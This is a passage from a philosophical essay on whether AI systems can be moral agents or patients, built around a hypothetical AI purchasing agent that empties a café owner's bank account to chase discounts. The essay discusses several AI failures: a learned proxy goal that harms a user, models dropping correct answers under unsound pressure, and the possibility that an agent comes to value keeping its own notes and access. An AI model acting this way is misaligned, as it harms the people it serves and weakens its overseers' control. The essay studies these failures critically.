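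Véliz also worries that a program can only follow proxies for morality. A programmer might tell a system never to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, and the system would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but sooner or later a case would come up that nobody had thought of. Semler rightly answers a similar argument by pointing out that the difficulty lies in writing morality down as rules, which has nothing to do with consciousness. Engineers also no longer write such rules for language models, which learn mostly from examples. But a system that learns from examples can pick up a proxy that nobody chose, as the café program did when it learned to chase discounts.

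### Understanding why something is wrong

A person could follow a moral rulebook perfectly and understand none of it. To say what understanding adds, Semler borrows six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Applied to the café, someone who understands why it was wrong to empty the account can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude that it was wrong from the fact that it left Ines unable to pay her rent;
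4. reach a similar conclusion about a similar case, such as spending a florist's payroll on cut-price vases;
5. give the right reason when told that emptying the account was wrong;
6. give the right reason when told that spending the florist's payroll was wrong.

None of these abilities involves a feeling. Véliz requires only some acquaintance with pleasure and pain. She doesn't think a moral agent must have felt every kind of pain, and notes that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

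Semler doubts that moral understanding comes from this acquaintance. Mel has been sad, but a person with depression could reasonably object if Mel claimed to understand depression on that basis. People who have never been refugees can see that being a refugee matters morally. Nobody can imagine what it is like to be an octopus, but people understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer.

The octopus may help Véliz as much as Semler. People who have felt pain can recognise that an octopus feels something broadly similar, even if they can't imagine the details, and that is all Véliz asks for. Semler acknowledges that the people in her examples are conscious, and that her claim is partly speculative because nothing yet has moral understanding without consciousness. She then asks her opponents why having felt a little pain should help an agent understand the rest of morality. The question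 is fair. The main facts in Ines's case are a spending limit, a warning that a manager read and disregarded, and a missed rent payment, and it is hard to say which of these an agent would fail to understand because it had never felt pain. Véliz could answer that none of it would matter if nobody minded, but an agent can know that people mind without minding anything itself.

### The evidence from psychopathy and autism

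Both sides also appeal to people whose emotional lives differ from most people's. Véliz uses psychopaths to show that intelligence alone doesn't make a moral agent. They can report what other people think is right, and some have high IQs, but they feel no remorse and do not appreciate moral reasons as moral reasons. Psychopaths can feel pleasure and pain, but Véliz argues that this doesn't contradict her view, because she claims that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is sufficient. A moral agent may also need emotions such as guilt and compassion, which she says only a sentient being can have. She adds that the psychopaths who tolerate the most pain tend to be the most callous, which suggests that they may be less sentient than other people.

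Kennett argued the other way in *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002) by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. Clinicians had described both groups as lacking empathy, yet autistic people did not seem to share the psychopath's indifference to morality. Kennett reasoned that a lack of empathy therefore could not explain that indifference. She took the moral thinking of autistic people to support Immanuel Kant, who based morality on reason, against Hume, who based it on feeling.

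Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, replies that Kennett conflates two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what someone else thinks or feels. Affective empathy is an emotional response that fits the other person's situation, such as compassion for a friend whose dog has died. Bollard argues that autistic people often have trouble with cognitive empathy but largely keep affective empathy, and that the reverse is true of psychopaths.

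Two of the experiments Bollard reviews show the difference. In one, by Marian Sigman and colleagues, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children noticed the distress less often than other children, but when it was obvious enough for them to notice, they responded emotionally and offered comfort as often as the others. In the other, Isabel Dziobek and colleagues showed people photographs and asked what the person pictured was feeling. Autistic participants did worse, but once the researchers told them the right answer, their emotional reactions matched everyone else's. Bollard concludes that affective empathy is a crucial part of how autistic people come to act morally. Elisa Aaltola, whose work Semler discusses, drew the stronger conclusion that moral agency requires affective empathy.

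These findings weaken Kennett's argument without establishing Aaltola's. As Semler points out, psychopaths might understand morality but not act on it, which would make them bad moral agents. Or they might fail to be moral agents for some other reason. The psychopaths Bollard describes are also impulsive, crave excitement and cannot stick to realistic goals, and some researchers blame these failures of self-control. Because these psychopaths have all these problems at once, comparing them with other people can't show which one matters.

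The comparison is also a limited guide to AI, because every participant in these studies could feel. Even a psychopath who understands what others are thinking but doesn't care about them is an imperfect model for a system without feelings. Much of the harm that psychopaths do comes from wanting things, such as money or excitement, and a system without feelings would presumably not crave excitement. At most, the studies suggest what human beings need to become moral.

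### Motives, and whether this is still moral agency

Feeling might still be needed for motivation, even if it is not needed for knowledge. Semler first answers that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only to increase their own pleasure. If someone can help a stranger because it is right, regardless of how helping feels, then a moral motive doesn't need a felt reward.

This does not fully answer Véliz. A woman who helps out of compassion is not seeking pleasure, but a feeling still motivates her. Semler's other answer is better. If a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, an agent without feelings can have desires, and it can want people to do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than a person, because satisfying them would bring it no enjoyment.

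Véliz would say that such an agent has no values, only "items on a list" with numbers for their importance. To people who expect intelligent machines to become moral agents, she replies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, citing the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. But if almost any goal is possible, concern for other people is possible too. The remaining disagreement is whether a goal that has all the same effects as caring, without the feeling, counts as caring, and no observation of the system's behaviour could settle that.

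Semler also expects critics to say that she has weakened the concept and that her robot would not truly be a moral agent. She defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, and argues that the robot is one. Critics who think only conscious intentional actions count have to explain what makes those special, without implying that people are not moral agents when they act without conscious thought, as drivers often do when they brake and steer.

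She concedes that this won't persuade everyone. Some theories of responsibility, such as Strawson's, centre on emotions. Madva, who develops Strawson's view, argues that members of a moral community must be able to feel resentment and gratitude as well as receive them. A zombie that shouts that it will never forgive someone is not angry, so Madva doubts that it is really blaming anyone. On this view, the robot could meet all of Semler's conditions and still be unable to take part in the practice of holding one another responsible.

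Semler's argument therefore shifts the burden of proof, though it doesn't show that feeling is unnecessary. Those who require feeling have to name the capacity that depends on it or defend an emotion-based theory of responsibility as a whole. Whether moral agency requires feeling makes little difference yet for the café program. Véliz would say that it cannot be a moral agent because it feels nothing. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that AI systems could be moral agents in principle, but that existing ones respond to moral reasons only in a very limited way.

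### Can anyone persuade a program?

Véliz supports her view with a testable claim. "You cannot *persuade* an algorithm to do something through giving it good reasons," she writes, because people can only program it one way or another. Her examples are systems that cannot consider an objection to what they do: spam filters, chess programs, and software that helps expensive, low-quality colleges find poor people to advertise to.

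Language models can do this. If Ines had written on Saturday evening that her rent was due on Monday, a current purchasing agent might well have kept that money aside without an engineer changing any of the model's weights. So the claim was a reasonable description of most software in 2021, but it is no longer true as stated.

It doesn't follow that the program would have responded to the reason in her message. Semler's thesis describes how developers teach chatbots to refuse offensive requests. People rank possible answers, and engineers train a second model to predict those rankings. The engineers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted rankings. If the rankers had preferred sexist answers, the chatbot would give sexist answers. Semler compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him, which isn't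 a moral reason.

The comparison is not decisive, because people also learn much of their morality from approval and scolding. Semler replies that children later learn to reflect critically on what others have taught them. But how a habit was learned doesn't settle what it responds to now. A better test is to look at cases where what pleases people isn't right.

One such test is a 2023 experiment, cited by Semler, in which Boshi Wang, Xiang Yue and Huan Sun had language models answer difficult questions and then challenged their answers. The models often gave up correct answers, even when the objection was invalid. An agent that changes its mind whatever anyone says to it is yielding to pressure rather than responding to reasons.

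A simple measure separates the two. Let $v$ be the share of wrong answers a model corrects after a sound objection, and $u$ the share of right answers it abandons after an unsound one. The difference $v - u$ shows how much the quality of the objection affects whether the model changes its answer. Suppose one model corrects 90% of its wrong answers but also abandons 85% of its right ones. It looks very open to persuasion, but it scores only 5 points. A second model corrects 80% and abandons 10%, so it scores 70 points, although it changes its mind less often.

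A high score would be good evidence against the claim that people can only program such a system, not persuade it. It would not show that the system feels the force of the reasons, so it would not refute Véliz's main premise. It also would not show that the persuasion lasts. Semler notes that when a user improves a chatbot's reasoning by asking it to go step by step, the improvement ends with the conversation. A purchasing agent that keeps notes might remember Ines's rent next month, but its underlying model would treat the next café owner exactly as before. By contrast, if someone persuades the bank manager that removing spending limits is wrong, he can apply the lesson to every customer.

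### What an investigator can check

Behdadi and Munthe would stop arguing about whether machines are truly moral agents and ask instead how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as assigning responsibility. Véliz finds this unsatisfying. She says people ask whether a machine is a moral agent because they need to know who must answer for what it does. Both approaches require finding out what the system can do.

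Semler's three parts of responding to reasons suggest what to look for. The first is noticing moral facts when nobody has pointed them out. A robot vacuum cleaner avoids bumping into people, but only as it avoids bumping into chairs. MedEthEx, an experimental program for medical dilemmas, weighed three duties to patients, but only when someone entered the case in a set form. A more sensitive system would raise a moral problem in the middle of other work. Asked to write code for breaking into a website, for example, it would object to the break-in even though its task was to write code. Checks on a purchasing agent could look like this:

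| What to check | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Does it notice moral facts on its own? | Mention the rent in a message about something else, then ask for coffee |
| Do those facts change what it does? | Compare its orders when the rent is due with its orders when the rent is already paid |
| Can it tell good reasons from bad ones? | Press it with sound and unsound objections, and see which ones move it |
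| Does its understanding carry over? | Replace the rent with something less familiar, such as a spoken promise to a neighbour |
| Does it hold out when a customer would prefer the wrong thing? | Have the customer insist on an order that cheats a third party |

These checks show whether moral facts affect what the system does, but they don't test for feeling. Someone who holds the sentience standard would need separate evidence of that, and Véliz puts the burden of proof on whoever says that the system is sentient. Passing the checks also wouldn't show that the system has beliefs and desires, which Semler argues existing AI systems lack.

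It is easy to mistake fluent moral talk for understanding. Semler describes a 2023 experiment with the Defining Issues Test, which gives people a moral dilemma and a list of considerations and asks which ones matter most. The researchers reported that GPT-4 reasoned at the level of graduate students. Semler objects that the dilemmas resembled well-known ones, which could have appeared in the model's training data, and that producing a moral reason doesn't show that the reason influenced the answer. Newer models would probably score higher, but that wouldn't answer her objection. In her thesis, she also cites models from 2024 and earlier that failed at long multiplication and multi-step questions. This evidence is out of date, since agents now carry out long tasks with many steps. It also had little to do with morality, because a system can plan a week's purchases perfectly and still ignore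 an obligation such as paying the rent.

The opposite mistake is to treat the usual human route to a moral judgment as the only one. Deborah Barnbaum and others have made this mistake in claiming that autistic people are not full moral agents because moral agency needs empathy and they have too little of it. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) disputes this claim, and *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* points out that many autistic people have moral understanding and that others rightly hold them accountable.

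In the café case, the same mistake would be to decide that because the program feels nothing, no one needs to examine how it handles moral facts. Suppose Ines had mentioned her rent in an earlier message. The program might have missed why the rent mattered, or it might have taken the rent into account and let the discount outweigh it. Engineers would have to correct these faults differently, and to find out which one occurred, they would have to test how the program's orders change when the rent does.

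## Deciding whether a moral agent must be owed anything

If Semler is right, a program could be a moral agent without feeling anything, but it might still be owed something. Suppose the bank replaces Ines's purchasing agent with a better program, and tests show that the new program notices moral facts and acts on them as reliably as a good employee. Some philosophers think such a program would have a claim on others simply because it was a moral agent. On their view every moral agent is also a moral patient, so the "pure agent" that Floridi and Sanders dismissed could not exist.

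This affects what the bank may do after another loss. It could publicly blame the program for something a manager made possible, and then delete it. If nobody owes the program anything, the bank has wronged only Ines and its other customers, by misleading them. If the program is a moral patient, the bank may also have wronged the program by scapegoating it.

### Which status comes first

People usually think moral agency is harder to attain than moral patiency. Babies and dogs are patients without being agents, and every human moral agent was a patient first. Jang (2023), in *Can AI Systems Be Moral Agents Without Being Moral Patients?*, argues that AI might reverse this order, because some systems may qualify as agents long before they qualify as patients. For a time, some artificial agents could then do wrong even though nobody could wrong them. Formosa and colleagues suggest much the same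 about non-conscious systems, because they think a patient must be conscious.

The case for separating the two statuses has four steps:

1. Moral agency depends on what a system can do, such as recognising moral reasons and acting on them.
2. A system could do all this without being conscious.
3. Nobody can wrong a thing that isn't conscious.
4. So there could be a moral agent that nobody can wrong.

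A baby feels pain from birth but takes years to learn what a promise is. Engineers work directly on reasoning and action, and nothing in that work guarantees experience. Moral agency therefore need not be a more advanced stage of moral patiency. Véliz would deny that agency can arise without experience, since she thinks nothing matters to a thing that cannot feel. Among those who accept this possibility, the remaining dispute is whether a thing must be conscious before anyone can wrong it.

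### Companies as moral agents

Philosophers had already debated a similar question about companies, which seem to act and do wrong but don't seem to feel. Peter French's 1979 paper "The Corporation as a Moral Person" started much of the modern debate. French pointed to a company's internal decision structure, a chart of who decides what, together with rules for recognising which decisions are the company's. One of his examples was Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. The executives might all have had private motives, but a vote that followed the company's procedures and carried out its policy was also the company's decision, made for the company's reasons.

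In 1979 French held that companies could be full moral persons, with the rights as well as the duties of such persons, so he did not separate agency from standing. *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs* describes two worries behind the debate. If companies are not moral agents, nobody can blame them for their wrongs, but if they are, people may have to grant them moral rights and then legal ones. Tom Donaldson tried to settle both worries by arguing that companies are moral agents but not moral persons.

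Donaldson's position requires companies to be agents in their own right. If a company's judgments only summarized its members' opinions, blaming the company would be shorthand for blaming its members. Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) used a voting problem called the discursive dilemma to show that a group's judgments can differ from its members'.

Suppose the bank has a complaints committee of three people. Its policy is to refund a customer if and only if the program went beyond her instruction ($p$) and the bank could have prevented the loss ($q$). If $r$ is the claim that the bank should refund Ines, the policy is then $r \leftrightarrow (p \land q)$.

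| | Program went beyond the instruction ($p$) | Bank could have prevented the loss ($q$) | Bank should refund Ines ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bram | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Anna, Bram and Chloe each apply the policy correctly. But if the committee takes a majority vote on each of the three claims, it has to tell Ines that her case meets both conditions and that she won't get a refund. To stay consistent, it could vote only on the two conditions and apply the policy to the results. It would then refund her, although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

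With one more condition, the committee can reach a decision that no member supports. Suppose the policy also requires the customer to complain within a month. Anna now thinks Ines complained too late but that the other two conditions are met. Bram rejects only the claim that the bank could have prevented the loss, and Chloe rejects only the claim that the program went beyond the instruction. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the committee approves the refund even though each member believes the policy rules it out.

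That doesn't make the committee a moral agent, because a spreadsheet could count the votes and apply the policy just as well. Pettit set three conditions for a group to be "fit to be held responsible". It must face a choice in which something morally important is at stake, be able to understand and get the evidence it needs to judge the options, and have enough control to choose according to that judgment. The spreadsheet doesn't meet these conditions because it cannot judge whether the policy is fair. A committee that can hear Ines's objections and revise the policy comes much closer to meeting them.

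### From companies to programs

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) applies similar conditions to AI. The system must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgments, have access to the relevant information, and have control over the choice. He adds that wanting someone to hold responsible is no reason to pick an entity that fails these conditions. For example, if a hurricane causes huge damage and few people are at fault, the hurricane still isn't responsible.

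Many companies can judge and change their own conduct through ethics committees and compliance departments. Pettit calls such a company "conversable" because outsiders can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. List sees no barrier in principle to an AI system doing the same. He suggests that a group agent is already a kind of AI system, one that runs on people instead of electronics. In 2021 he did not claim that any truly conversable AI system existed yet. Current models can discuss reasons, but those discussions may not affect what they do, which is what the tests in the previous section were meant to check.

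List acknowledges that the comparison has a limit. A company's thoughts and actions are made up of its members' thoughts and actions, while the people who build a program only cause its behavior. Nobody votes inside the café program, so the discursive dilemma is no evidence that its judgments are its own. List thinks the program's case is easier in this respect, because its states were never made up of anyone's opinions.

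List argues that both companies and AI systems could be responsible, but denies that either has intrinsic moral significance at present. A university has the right to own buildings and sign contracts only because this helps it teach and do research, which benefits people. List calls such rights derivative. He thinks non-derivative rights, such as human rights, require phenomenal consciousness or at least the potential for it. He thinks responsibility doesn't, so he expects the world to contain moral agents that matter only for the sake of others. A future AI system built more like a brain might be conscious, which would make it a candidate for non-derivative rights.

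List's argument for this conclusion can be challenged. He notes that if moral status depended on the capacities that make something an agent, a sufficiently capable company or program would have the same status as a human being. He offers the consciousness condition to those who find this unacceptable. The condition fits ordinary judgments about people, apes and companies, and it avoids arbitrarily favouring one species. But List gives little reason to adopt it to anyone who finds the result acceptable, at least for AI.

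Judgments about companies may also be a poor guide here. A company's owners, employees and customers already matter morally, so counting the company as well can feel like counting them twice. An AI system has no members, so that feeling would not be evidence about whether the system is owed anything.

### Do companies borrow feeling from their members?

Companies are made up of people who have feelings. One might think that if Ines's bank is ashamed of what happened, that is only because some of its employees are. An AI system has no employees, so the fact that companies can be moral agents might not help us decide whether a system without feelings could be one.

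Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, give the most detailed reply. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt and indignation. In their account, guilt keeps a person's attention on the wrong and moves them to make amends and change, without their first working out whether an apology would benefit them. They argue that a company can have a state with the same effects, even if the company has no conscious experience.

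Their invented company, Acme, makes industrial chemicals, and a competitor, B-Corp, accuses it of polluting a river. A quick investigation finds some support for the accusation, and Acme's board adopts the position that the company is responsible. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong and begins the expensive work of assessing the damage. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false, because employees often carry out policies they disagree with.

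Later, a thorough investigation finds that B-Corp polluted the river and accused Acme to escape blame. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers retaliating. Björnsson and Hess treat this as the company's equivalent of indignation.

Björnsson and Hess respond to the cynical view that Acme apologised to protect its image. They argue that once a company has a policy of compensating people it has harmed, finding that it is responsible can trigger the policy directly, even if the company adopted the policy partly to protect its image. Human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful, and people don't conclude from this that all guilt is fake. Some people think guilt has to hurt, and Björnsson and Hess reply that a company trying to change its values comes into conflict with its own habits and earlier commitments. The conflict is disruptive, and the company tries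 to avoid it much as a person tries to avoid pain.

LeBar (2019) replies that Björnsson and Hess have to show that the collective itself, and not just its human members, has the relevant properties. The Acme case goes some way towards this, because it shows that the company can respond to its wrongdoing when no employee feels guilty about it. But Björnsson and Hess say that Acme relies on its members to know which reactions are appropriate, and those members have felt guilt at other times. The case doesn't show whether a company could work out how to make amends if nobody in it had ever felt guilty.

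An AI model is in a similar position, since it learns about guilt from what people have written. So Acme is a reasonable precedent for an agent that does not feel but depends on what others have felt, though not for moral agency in a world where nobody had ever felt anything.

Björnsson and Hess deny that their argument makes companies moral patients, but they don't defend this at length. Hess had rejected the inference from moral agency to moral patiency in an earlier paper. Bill Wringe, by contrast, has argued that Kant's rule against treating others merely as means also protects groups. Björnsson and Hess also admit that some readers will find it absurd that Acme could feel anything like guilt, and will conclude that Acme was never an agent.

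### Kant's reason for joining the two

Kant thought that the capacity that makes someone subject to morality also gives her a claim on others. A person is autonomous when she can step back from her inclinations, ask whether an aim is worth pursuing and govern herself by the answer. Kant held that this capacity gives her dignity, so nobody may use her merely as a means. Other things have only a price, and people may use and replace them.

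On this view, something must have autonomy to be a moral agent or an end in itself, and having it is enough for both. In *Two Ways to Matter*, Doug Smith applies Kant's standard to current AI systems and finds them close to tools, because they show no sign of questioning whether the goals they are given are worth pursuing. Smith thinks the same systems might already matter by the sentience standard, since it is unclear whether they feel anything. One school could therefore consider Ines's program a patient and the other a tool, even if both agree on how it behaves.

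Whether Kant's argument rules out moral agents that are owed nothing depends on how much moral agency requires. Semler and List require an agent to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A purchasing agent could do this by keeping back money for Ines's rent because she would otherwise lose her café, without ever having asked whether working for café owners was a worthwhile end. A Kantian would say that this program serves other people's ends well but isn't a moral agent, because it hasn't chosen its own. But Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control doesn't require an agent to have chosen its ultimate ends, so someone who uses it as the test of responsibility can allow for responsible agents that Kant's argument doesn't cover.

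Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account of artificial persons similarly leaves room for a moral agent that isn't a person, because it requires a person to have both a sense of justice and a conception of the good. A program with only a sense of justice might treat everyone fairly, and so be a moral agent, while having no idea of a good life for itself.

### Wanting something without feeling anything

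A second argument is based on desires. On the standard theory of action, anything that acts has desires. If frustrating a being's desires is enough to harm it, then anything that can act for moral reasons can also be harmed, whether or not it can feel anything.

In *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?*, Vaidya defends a view of this kind. He holds that moral standing depends on intelligence tied to preferences and doesn't require sentience. Since companies have both intelligence and preferences, he concludes that they have standing. Kenneth Silver (2019) had also argued that those who accept corporate agency should accept that companies can be worthy of moral consideration, though he admits it sounds absurd to say that McDonald's has moral rights. Vaidya reads Silver as reaching his conclusion by attributing sentience to companies, a step Vaidya thinks is unnecessary.

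Nye and Yoldas (2021), in *Artificial Moral Patients*, set a stricter test for AI. They argue that people can owe a system duties to benefit it and not to harm it only if it has a mind, which requires it to be a true intentional system, one that really has states about the world. Such a system must be "systematically flexible". They advise being especially alert to the possibility that exploratory robots and artificial personal assistants meet this test. A purchasing agent is a kind of personal assistant, and developers are trying hard to make such programs flexible.

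Not every frustrated desire harms the person who has it, which weakens this argument and helps the case for separation. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger on a journey, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and then forgetting about it. If the stranger recovered years later, Parfit's desire would be fulfilled, but he found it implausible that this would make his own life go better. A moral agent's moral desires are often like this, because they are about other people. A program that wanted only for its customers to be able to pay their rent would have a reason to act. If Ines missed her rent, the program's desire would be frustrated, but she would be the one harmed.

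A desire-based theory can therefore allow for a moral agent that nobody can harm, if that agent wants nothing for itself. It is uncertain whether developers could build one. An agent that plans over weeks usually has to preserve its notes and its access to an account, and it may come to pursue these for their own sake. If it did, a desire-based theorist would have more reason to say that the bank could harm it.

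### The robust agency route

The most influential version of the argument for AI comes from Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a report which argues that some AI systems may realistically become moral patients in the near future. It describes two routes to that status, one through consciousness and one through what it calls robust agency. The second has two premises:

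- **A moral premise:** robust agency is enough to make something a moral patient.
- **A factual premise:** some kinds of planning, reasoning and choosing between actions are enough for robust agency, and some AI systems will soon have them.

Robust agency is more than pursuing a goal, which a bacterium can do. Long, Sebo and colleagues distinguish several levels. An intentional agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also consider whether it endorses them, and a rational agent can assess whether they are justified. The researchers don't claim to know that either premise is true, but they argue that the chance is high enough for companies to start assessing their systems and preparing policies.

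So evidence that a program can be held responsible also strengthens the case that it is owed something. Suppose an investigator gives the moral premise a 20% chance of being true and the café program a 10% chance of being a robust agent. If the two are independent, the chance that the program is a moral patient by this route is $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, or 2%. Tests then show that a newer program reflects on its own plans and abandons those it finds unfair to customers. The investigator gives this program a 60% chance of being a robust agent, so the chance that it is a moral patient by this route is 12%. The bank may have ordered the tests to show that the program, rather than the manager, could be responsible for a loss, but the results also make it more likely that the bank owes the program something.

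*Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that increasingly agentic systems take part in moral life but doubts that this obliges anyone to be polite to them. It suggests that people may instead have a duty to build systems with stable, virtuous dispositions. In November 2025, the author added that the argument supports moral agency and not patienthood. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence from planning and reasoning, but it depends on rejecting the premise that a moral agent must be owed something, which no test of a program could settle.

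Walt and Schwartzman (2024), in *Morality, Ontology, and Corporate Rights*, make the same kind of point about companies. They argue that being an intentional agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status, and that a moral theory has to say which properties count. If they are right, we can't conclude that something has moral status just because it is an agent, or that it lacks moral status just because it has no feelings.

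Anyone who accepts that moral agency brings moral standing also has to say how much standing it brings. *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote* argues that if Pettit's conditions are the right ones and companies meet them, companies in a liberal democracy should have the vote. Few people would accept that. A weaker view is that being a moral agent might entitle something to a fair hearing before others blame it, but not to a vote. That view would be enough for someone who wanted to protect a program from being scapegoated.

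### Whether agents of both kinds should do the same work

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, rejects Indifference, the view that if moral agents can exist that nobody can wrong, they should be able to do any job that a human moral agent can. She thinks a patient has no moral reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors, but sometimes has a moral reason to prefer a human doctor to an equally competent artificial moral agent, even if the artificial one makes equally good moral decisions.

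Semler traces the difference to two asymmetries. Human agents are moral patients, while artificial agents are not if they lack consciousness. Human agents also feel emotions, while artificial agents have at most states that work like emotions. Semler thinks these differences matter in relationships and for some forms of responsibility. A surgeon who makes a fatal mistake can feel remorse in front of the family, and the mistake can damage her own life. A program could explain the mistake just as accurately, but the family might still feel that nobody had faced them.

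Her argument gives someone who thinks moral agency can exist without moral patiency a reason for caution about where to use such agents. On her account, accepting that a program can make moral decisions also doesn't commit anyone to letting it replace the person who would have answered for those decisions, though a bank might like to treat the two as one.

### Bryson's case for building neither

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks it is a mistake to start by asking what AI systems deserve, because people decide what these systems are like. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (Bryson, 2018) argues that people could build AI systems as moral agents or as moral patients, but that neither is desirable. She concludes, "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to."

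Bryson (2016) gives the reasoning in an earlier paper with the same main title. She defines an action as moral if the agent has more than one option, its society regards at least one of them as more beneficial than the others, and the agent can recognise which one its society approves of and act on that. Some animals meet this definition. Bryson once broke a rule among capuchin monkeys that whoever holds a thing owns it, and the whole colony barked at her. A machine could easily recognise which actions people approve of. But Bryson thinks it would make sense to say that a machine chose the worse action of its own volition only if its workings were so obscure that people's sole option was to punish it and hope it learned. She sees no good reason to build such a machine, and doesn't think training a neural network makes a system that obscure.

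She then compares the benefits and harms of making AI systems into moral subjects. It would flatter the people who built them, and might in the long run be a simpler way to control very complex systems. But it would also make it easier for the sellers and operators of AI to escape responsibility, and citizens might blame a robot for deaths in a war instead of the politician who sent it. Bryson argues that people needn't settle whether AI systems have experiences, because designers can avoid giving them motives that involve suffering, such as a fear of injury or a longing for status.

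Bryson's reasoning about responsibility does not require designers to foresee everything. If a dog kills a child, nobody accuses its owner of murder, but the owner may be guilty of negligence. The same applies to the software company, which released a model with a known fault. Her claim that people have "perfect control" over how they create a robot is harder to accept, since no engineer chose the café program's tendency to seek discounts.

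That weakens her advice in one respect. If training can produce an unwanted habit, it might also produce a preference about the system's own future, and on a desire-based view such a preference could create obligations without any suffering. Leaving out pain would then not be enough to avoid building a moral patient. Developers would also have to test for preferences that nobody intended, and Nye and Yoldas would look for them first in the long-running assistants that customers want.

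List's advice about agency conflicts with Bryson's. List wants regulators to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is a responsible moral agent or someone else takes full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Bryson would also object that people could easily shift blame onto a system certified as responsible.

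The two proposals are closer in practice. A bank could have its AI purchasing agent check when the rent is due and refuse any order that would leave too little to pay it, while a named manager remained responsible for the spending limit. The agent would need to respond to some moral facts, as List wants, but the bank could not use that ability to excuse the manager.

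## When nobody seems responsible: the responsibility gap

In the original café case, a manager at the bank is to blame because he read the warning and switched off the spending limit. But suppose the developer had tested the model for overbuying and found none, and the bank had kept a limit of 500 euros per order. Overnight, the program finds a supplier that bases its discount on the total of a customer's weekend orders. It places 19 orders of just under 500 euros each, which empties the account. No purchasing agent had done this before. Ines loses the same 9,400 euros, but the developer, the bank and Ines herself now all seem to have an excuse.

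In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias named the cases where nobody seems responsible and argued that machines that learn would make them increasingly common.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility between a machine's maker and its operator. In his view, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator. It describes how the machine will behave, so the operator can predict the results of using it, and she accepts responsibility for them by switching it on. If the machine does something the manual doesn't provide for, the maker is responsible. Common knowledge can take the place of a written manual. Everyone knows how a candle works, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

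His argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A maker has control because it fixes how the machine works, and it passes that control to the operator through the manual.
3. A machine that goes on learning while people use it changes the rules it acts by, so the maker cannot fix its behaviour and no manual can describe it.
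4. So for some of what the machine does, neither the maker nor the operator has enough control.
5. The machine isn't responsible either.
6. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias takes step 5 for granted, because he is writing about the people around the machine. He illustrates the rest with four cases.

A rover on Mars films the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. Then it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover decided based on what it had learned on Mars. A lift system that adapts to traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor of an office tower for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. A program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images rarely misses a cancer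 but sometimes reports one in a healthy patient. A robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child.

Some of these cases support the argument better than others. The rover harms nobody except its owner. The cancer program's designers knowingly accepted false alarms because they preferred them to missed tumours, and Matthias himself says that society accepts the risk for the benefits. The robot pet supports the argument best, because it injures someone through a habit that nobody programmed into it. Even so, a manufacturer that lets a robot teach itself new ways of running in homes with small children could be expected to limit its speed.

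### Why learning brings errors

Matthias's most original point is about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and adjusts itself according to the results. He describes a tower with 90 floors and 16 lifts. If the 34th floor hosts a week-long conference, the system controlling the lifts should learn to keep idle lifts there, and to stop when the conference ends. It can learn this only by experimenting on real passengers.

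One simple version of the method shows how errors follow. The system usually sends the lift it rates best, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one of its $k$ lifts at random, in case its ratings are out of date. The share of calls that get a lift it rates as worse is

$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{k-1}{k}$$

With 16 lifts and $\varepsilon = 2\%$, the share is 1.875%, or about 37 calls a day in a building with 2,000 daily calls. The builder could set $\varepsilon$ to zero, but then the system might keep sending the same lifts long after the traffic had changed. Matthias concludes that errors are a condition of learning, not a flaw in the product. Even a proof that the system will eventually approach the best average waiting time does not rule out errors along the way.

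He adds that statistics can't help decide who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that a given lift won't fail. This seems to overlook that the builder knows some calls will go badly, even if she doesn't know which 37, and that she chose the rate. That choice is reasonable for lifts. But she would be reckless to use the same rule to control a hospital ventilator, and not knowing which patient would suffer wouldn't excuse her.

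Developers of most current AI models have less of an excuse than the builder of Matthias's lifts, because these models usually stay fixed during use and developers can test them before anyone depends on them. But Matthias's point about opacity still holds, since tests may miss problems, as the developer's tests did in the case of the 19 orders.

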